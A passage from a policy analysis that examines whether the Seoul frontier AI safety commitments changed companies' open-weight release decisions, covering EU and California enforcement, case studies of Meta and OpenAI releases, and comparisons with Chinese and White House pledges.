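### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

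The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission has not named them. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a violation.

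If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter whose signatories warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

The AI Office should find an open model easier to test, because it can download the weights. Its other powers are weaker once a model is public. It could order a developer to stop distributing the weights in Europe, but it could not retrieve the copies that people already have. A fine might deter the next careless release. To stop a dangerous release, the AI Office would have to act before the developer published the weights.

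The duties began on 2 August 2025, and developers have a transitional period for models already on the market by then, such as Llama 4. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days later, so the transitional period does not cover it.

### California can fine a company for breaking its own rules

California's Senate Bill 53 comes closer to enforcing the Seoul commitments. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which fits a public download well, and it has no exemption for open weights.

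The law's requirements for an open release therefore depend largely on what the company has written in its framework. Version 2 of Meta's framework includes fine-tuning tests before Meta publishes a frontier model's weights. If Meta skipped those tests while that rule was in force, California would have a fairly clear case, though there is no evidence that Meta has done so. A violation by Google would be harder to prove, because its exception for open releases depends on its own judgement of benefits and risks. The SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework.

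A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less. On 31 December 2025, the day before the California law took effect, xAI revised the framework that contained its numerical limits, and by the following June it had removed the values. The timing doesn't prove that the law was the reason, but a company is much less likely to violate a limit it hasn't stated. The European code reduces this problem by setting criteria for what a framework must contain.

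The fine is also small for the companies it covers. Meta spent $14.3 billion on its stake in Scale AI, or 14,300 times the maximum fine for one violation. Under the EU's rules, a company with €100 billion in sales could face a fine of €3 billion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

### Which signatories do these laws reach?

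California requires developers to publish a framework if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The computing threshold is ten times the European one. At the rate assumed earlier for Mistral's chips, Large 4 would have needed about 300 days of training to reach it.

| Seoul signatories | European code | California's framework duty |
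|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Almost certainly applies |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | Almost certainly applies |
| Meta | Refused | Almost certainly applies |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Probably applies |
| Cohere, IBM, Mistral AI | Signed | Probably does not apply |
| NVIDIA | Not listed | Unclear |
| 01.AI, G42, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.AI | Not listed | Probably does not apply |

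The companies in the last row may still have legal duties. Z.AI and MiniMax must comply with the EU's safety rules if they offer a model with systemic risk in Europe, even though neither signed the code. Naver and Samsung come under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and includes safety obligations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

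The Seoul pledge may be the only commitment on severe risks that could apply to open models from G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, unless the two organizations train much larger models.

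## Did signing change any decision to publish weights?

No signatory appears to have said publicly, in announcements, release notes, interviews or testimony, that it withheld, delayed or altered an open-weight release because of the Seoul commitments. The pledge led several companies to publish safety frameworks, and Meta's framework may have affected how the company prepared Muse Spark Open for release.

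Companies' silence about the Seoul commitments doesn't prove that signing had no effect. Staff who decide on a release apply their company's framework and needn't mention the pledge behind it. A company might also drop the idea of an open release early because it expects the model to fail its tests, and outsiders would never hear about it. But companies like to advertise their restraint. When OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests, its chief executive announced the delay himself, and he could easily have mentioned Seoul if it had played a part.

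### What would count as an effect

To show that signing changed a release, one would need to establish four things:

1. The company planned an open release, then withheld, delayed or altered it.
2. A threshold for severe risk was the reason.
3. The company had that threshold because of the Seoul commitments.
4. Rival explanations, such as competition, revenue or law, fail.

The fourth test is strict. If a company's threshold requires it to keep a model's weights private, but it would have done so anyway to sell access to the model, the threshold made no difference to that decision. The threshold could still matter a year later if the company would rather give the model away and only the threshold prevents it.

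The table applies the tests to the strongest candidates.

| Release | Did the company change a planned open release? | Was a threshold the reason? | Did the threshold come from Seoul? | Do rival explanations fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta), kept closed in April 2026 | Unclear | Possibly | Partly | No |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta), October 2026 | Yes, by adding safety training | Possibly | Partly | No |
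| gpt-oss (OpenAI), delayed in July 2025 | Yes | Only indirectly | No | No |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI), released in stages in August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Large 4 (Mistral AI), released in stages in October 2026 | No, the stages were the plan | No, Mistral had published none | No | No |

None of them passes all four. The two Meta releases come closest, and they are easier to understand together.

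### Was Muse Spark too dangerous to publish?

Meta's own tests gave it a reason to keep Muse Spark's weights private. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* disclosed elevated risks before mitigations, including in chemistry and biology. According to the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, tests without safeguards could not rule out a "high" rating for chemical and biological risk for either the Contemplating version or the original model. By July 2026, Meta could not rule out a high rating for Muse Spark 1.1 in cybersecurity either.

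In each case Meta concluded that its mitigations reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", so it could release the model. But it was assessing closed releases, which for the first two models meant use in Meta's own assistant. If Meta had been assessing a public download, it would have had to assume that attackers could retrain the models, and it might well have reached a different conclusion.

Meta's new framework could have stopped an open release of Muse Spark in April, but it is much less clear that it did. When Meta introduced the framework, it wrote that the standards apply to frontier models whether they are open, closed or available through an API. It did not say that Muse Spark had failed the standard for an open release.

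There is also no sign that Meta had planned to publish these weights. The best evidence for such a plan is that Meta had published its earlier flagships. But Zuckerberg had already warned in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. According to Fortune (2025), one of the risks he had in mind was that AI might become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". None of the thresholds in Meta's framework measures that risk, which concerns the purpose of the technology.

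### Other reasons to keep it closed

Competition explains the decision at least as well. Anyone who downloads a model can study its design, and The Next Web (2026) argued that publishing Muse Spark would have given up the advantage of keeping Meta's innovations private while rivals were trying to close a capability gap. Rivals can also train their own models on an open model's answers without the limits that a closed service can impose. Meta had good reason to worry about its position after the poor reception of Llama 4, which Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* says forced the change of strategy.

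Revenue is a weaker explanation, at least in the short run. At launch, Meta offered the API only to selected partners, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even less accessible than rivals' paid models. If Meta had wanted to earn money from access, it would have opened the API to everyone. It may have cared more about making its own apps stand out, or it may have been cautious.

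Law doesn't seem to explain the closure. As Constantin pointed out, the EU's exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk, so the developer of a very large model has the same safety duties whether the model is open or closed. In the United States, opening a model could even reduce scrutiny. The Trump administration told developers in August 2026 that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety testing, according to Business Standard.

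Meta's later actions fit the competitive explanation better than the threshold one. In October it released the weights of a model based on Muse Spark 1.2, six weeks after launching version 1.3, and kept its best models closed. If Meta's motive was to protect its lead, it could publish an older model as soon as it had a better one. If a threshold had been decisive in April, Meta should have found it harder to publish a later and stronger version.

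Meta's commercial interests had also shifted by then. Fortune suggested that Meta returned to open weights partly to reassure investors and to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Open weights set Meta apart from those companies and gave it an argument for political support.

Both motives may have been present in April, and either alone may have been enough. In that case, the threshold didn't change the outcome, but it remained as a safeguard when the commercial motive disappeared in August.

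### Did the threshold matter in October?

Muse Spark Open is a better test of the pledge than Muse Spark because Meta now wanted to publish the weights, and its results for version 1.1 gave it a reason to hesitate.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that the company gave the model additional safety training for that reason. It adds that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". This is probably the clearest example of a signatory changing an open-weight model for safety and connecting the release to its thresholds in the same announcement.

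But Meta doesn't say that the model would have failed without the extra training, or that it did the training because of a threshold. Meta could have had other reasons to make the model refuse more often. Businesses that build on the model don't want it to embarrass them, and Meta would face criticism if people misused it in the first week after release. Without a test result from before the training, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold made a difference.

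Meta also doesn't explain in the announcement how a relative of Muse Spark 1.1 came to meet the thresholds as a downloadable model. Meta may have retrained the model as an attacker would and found it less dangerous than it had feared. It may have decided that the extra safety training was enough, which would be a poor reason, since attackers can undo that training. Or the thresholds in its newest framework may be easier to meet. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report, which should make it possible to tell these explanations apart.

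The Seoul commitments played a limited part in this. Meta opened its 2025 framework with a reference to the commitments and based the framework's scope on them. The scope section of version 2 no longer refers to Seoul, and the October announcement does not mention it. By then California law required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so Meta would have needed some kind of thresholds even if it had never signed. At most, Seoul probably led Meta to produce its first framework earlier, which gave it more time to develop the procedures it used in October.

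### gpt-oss and the staged releases

OpenAI's second delay of gpt-oss clearly passes the first test, because the company had planned to launch the model the following week and postponed the launch to run safety evaluations. Those evaluations compared the model with a threshold, which it did not reach, so the check at most delayed the release.

OpenAI is unlikely to have delayed the release for legal advantage, because by publishing in August it just missed the transitional period in the EU's rules. A commercial motive is harder to rule out. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open competitor, during the tests, and OpenAI may have wanted a few more weeks to improve its own model, though there is no direct evidence of this.

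The case fails the third test in any event. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* five months before the Seoul summit, so it had already decided to measure its models against thresholds and would presumably have tested gpt-oss without the pledge.

No Chinese or European signatory seems to have withheld a model it had planned to publish. Z.AI let vetted partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, and Mistral did something similar with Large 4. Neither company has named a test result that changed its plans. 01.AI kept its strongest model, Yi-Lightning, closed in October 2024, four months before it signed, so the pledge can't have been the reason.

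There may be no examples because a rule about dangerous frontier models has no effect until a company has such a model and wants to publish it. Most open-weight models have trailed the frontier by months, and many of their developers have either set no thresholds or found that their models fall below the ones they set. The absence of withheld releases is therefore consistent both with a pledge that has no force and with one that almost nothing has yet triggered.

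### Frameworks, tests and releases

The pledge could have affected what companies write, how they test and what they release. The evidence becomes weaker in that order.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their safety frameworks in 2023, and Magic published its own seven months before it signed the pledge. Signing can't have prompted these three frameworks, and it probably didn't prompt Google's, which came out in the same month as the summit. The other eight companies with frameworks published them after signing. Six of them (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) had nine months in which to publish, but all did so in February 2025, most likely because the deadline fell that month.

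xAI's draft, which carried the date of the deadline but exempted every model the company had, is especially good evidence that the deadline mattered, and also that its effect could be shallow.

Half of the Seoul signatories had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would have internal and external testers probe their models for biological, chemical, cyber and other risks. Before it had a safety framework, Meta studied whether Llama 3 helped people plan attacks. Signing at Seoul can have added little to this testing, except by giving companies a threshold to compare the results against.

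Signing would be expected to have a larger effect on companies that had made no earlier promise, such as MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.AI. These companies have published the least about dangerous abilities. Meta's preparedness reports are more encouraging, because they contain ratings from before and after mitigation, and Meta produced them under a framework that began as a response to Seoul.

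The only release decisions that signing might have changed are the ones in the table. A before-and-after comparison doesn't suggest a general retreat from openness. Mistral had kept its previous Large model closed, but it published the weights of Large 2 two months after signing. A little over a year after signing, OpenAI published its first open language model since GPT-2. Meta did become less open, but only after almost two years, and it then partly reversed that change.

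### Do companies that didn't sign publish more?

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never signed the Seoul commitments. All three publish the weights of very capable models. Business Standard named Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash in August 2026 as open models that rival the top American systems. V4-Flash sounds like one of DeepSeek's lighter models, but the company has also published flagships such as R1. Counting all three as companies that publish their strongest weights gives this comparison:

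| Group | Publish the weights of their strongest model |
|---|---|
| All signatories | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Signatories outside China | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| Chinese signatories | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot | 3 of 3 (100%) |

Of the companies that signed, 40% published weights, compared with 100% of those that didn't. Almost half of that 60-point gap disappears when only Chinese companies are compared. The rest is due to one signatory, 01.AI, which was already withholding the weights of its best model before it signed and then stopped training large models.

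The numbers are also too small to show much. Eleven of these 23 companies publish their strongest weights. If signing were unrelated to publishing, the chance that three companies drawn at random would all be among the eleven is (11/23) × (10/22) × (9/21) ≈ 9%. But these three weren't drawn at random. They are famous because they publish strong open models, so a comparison that starts with them is bound to find that non-signatories are open.

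A more basic problem is that companies chose whether to sign. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI kept their best models closed before Seoul, so a promise to hold back dangerous models suited their business. A company whose strategy depends on publishing everything has more to lose from such a promise. If this influenced who signed, signatories would be less open than other companies even if the pledge had no effect.

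The organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu (now Z.AI) signed there, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Singer doesn't think the others necessarily lacked interest. The Chinese government was trying to show that it welcomed AI after years of tough regulation of technology companies, and he thinks it may have considered red lines too restrictive.

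### China's own commitments

Some of the companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments made a similar promise in China. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). (An English copy of the text calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest".) All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments are on this first list, with MiniMax under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu Technology. Moonshot is not on it.

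The Chinese pledge's six commitments cover safety teams, testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research. The companies promise to test models before releasing or updating them, to set "realistic safety risk baselines" and to adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The Seoul text does not refer to open source directly.

It has no equivalent of paragraph IV, however. A company that signed it has not promised to hold back a model whose risks exceed its baselines, and can decide for itself which measures are appropriate for an open release. Singer sees this as the main difference between the two pledges, because the Seoul commitments are fundamentally about setting red lines and deciding what to do when a model reaches them.

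The Chinese pledge may still influence the companies that signed it more. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance behind the pledge, and Singer notes that the alliance's earlier projects came before binding rules, including those on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might therefore treat such a pledge as advance notice of regulation.

This makes the comparison with non-signatories even harder. DeepSeek and Alibaba accepted a looser safety pledge, so they can't serve as examples of companies without one. If both pledges made companies a little more careful, comparing the two groups would hide the effect. Moonshot appears to be the only one of the three that made neither promise, and one company is a weak control group.

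The Chinese pledge doesn't seem to have held back any open release. DeepSeek published R1 the month after it signed, and Alibaba has continued to publish its Qwen models. These releases do not break the pledge, since it does not require companies to withhold anything.

### Lessons from the White House pledges

The closest precedent for the Seoul commitments is the voluntary set that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, which researchers have studied in much more detail.

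Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored sixteen companies on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator describes. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

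The companies did worst on protecting proprietary and unreleased model weights, with an average of 17%. The sixteen companies earned about eight of 48 possible points, three per company, and all of these went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eleven companies with no points included Cohere, IBM, Meta and NVIDIA, which have all published the weights of their strongest models at some time since Seoul. A company that publishes its weights may see less reason to describe how it protects them, although it still has to protect them until they are published.

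These scores probably understate what the companies did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their weights. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise.

High scores are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without the White House pledge. On the pledge's first anniversary, the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* reported that companies were attacking their own models more often and putting more watermarks on AI-generated content, but that it was "not clear what the commitments have changed".

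Several people who spoke to the news site Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* were more positive. They considered the White House commitments a good first step, because voluntary promises are faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see early versions of future rules. Something similar happened after Seoul, when companies wrote frameworks voluntarily and California later required large developers to publish and follow them. If signing at Seoul ends up changing open releases, it may do so mostly through voluntary frameworks becoming law.

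Wang and colleagues trace much of the uncertainty to a design flaw in the White House pledge, which had no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. The Seoul pledge is somewhat better because outsiders could at least check whether each company had published its framework.

The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each promise and what they would have done without it. For open-weight models, this would take little work. For each release, a company could state what it had planned before the tests and what it changed because of the results.
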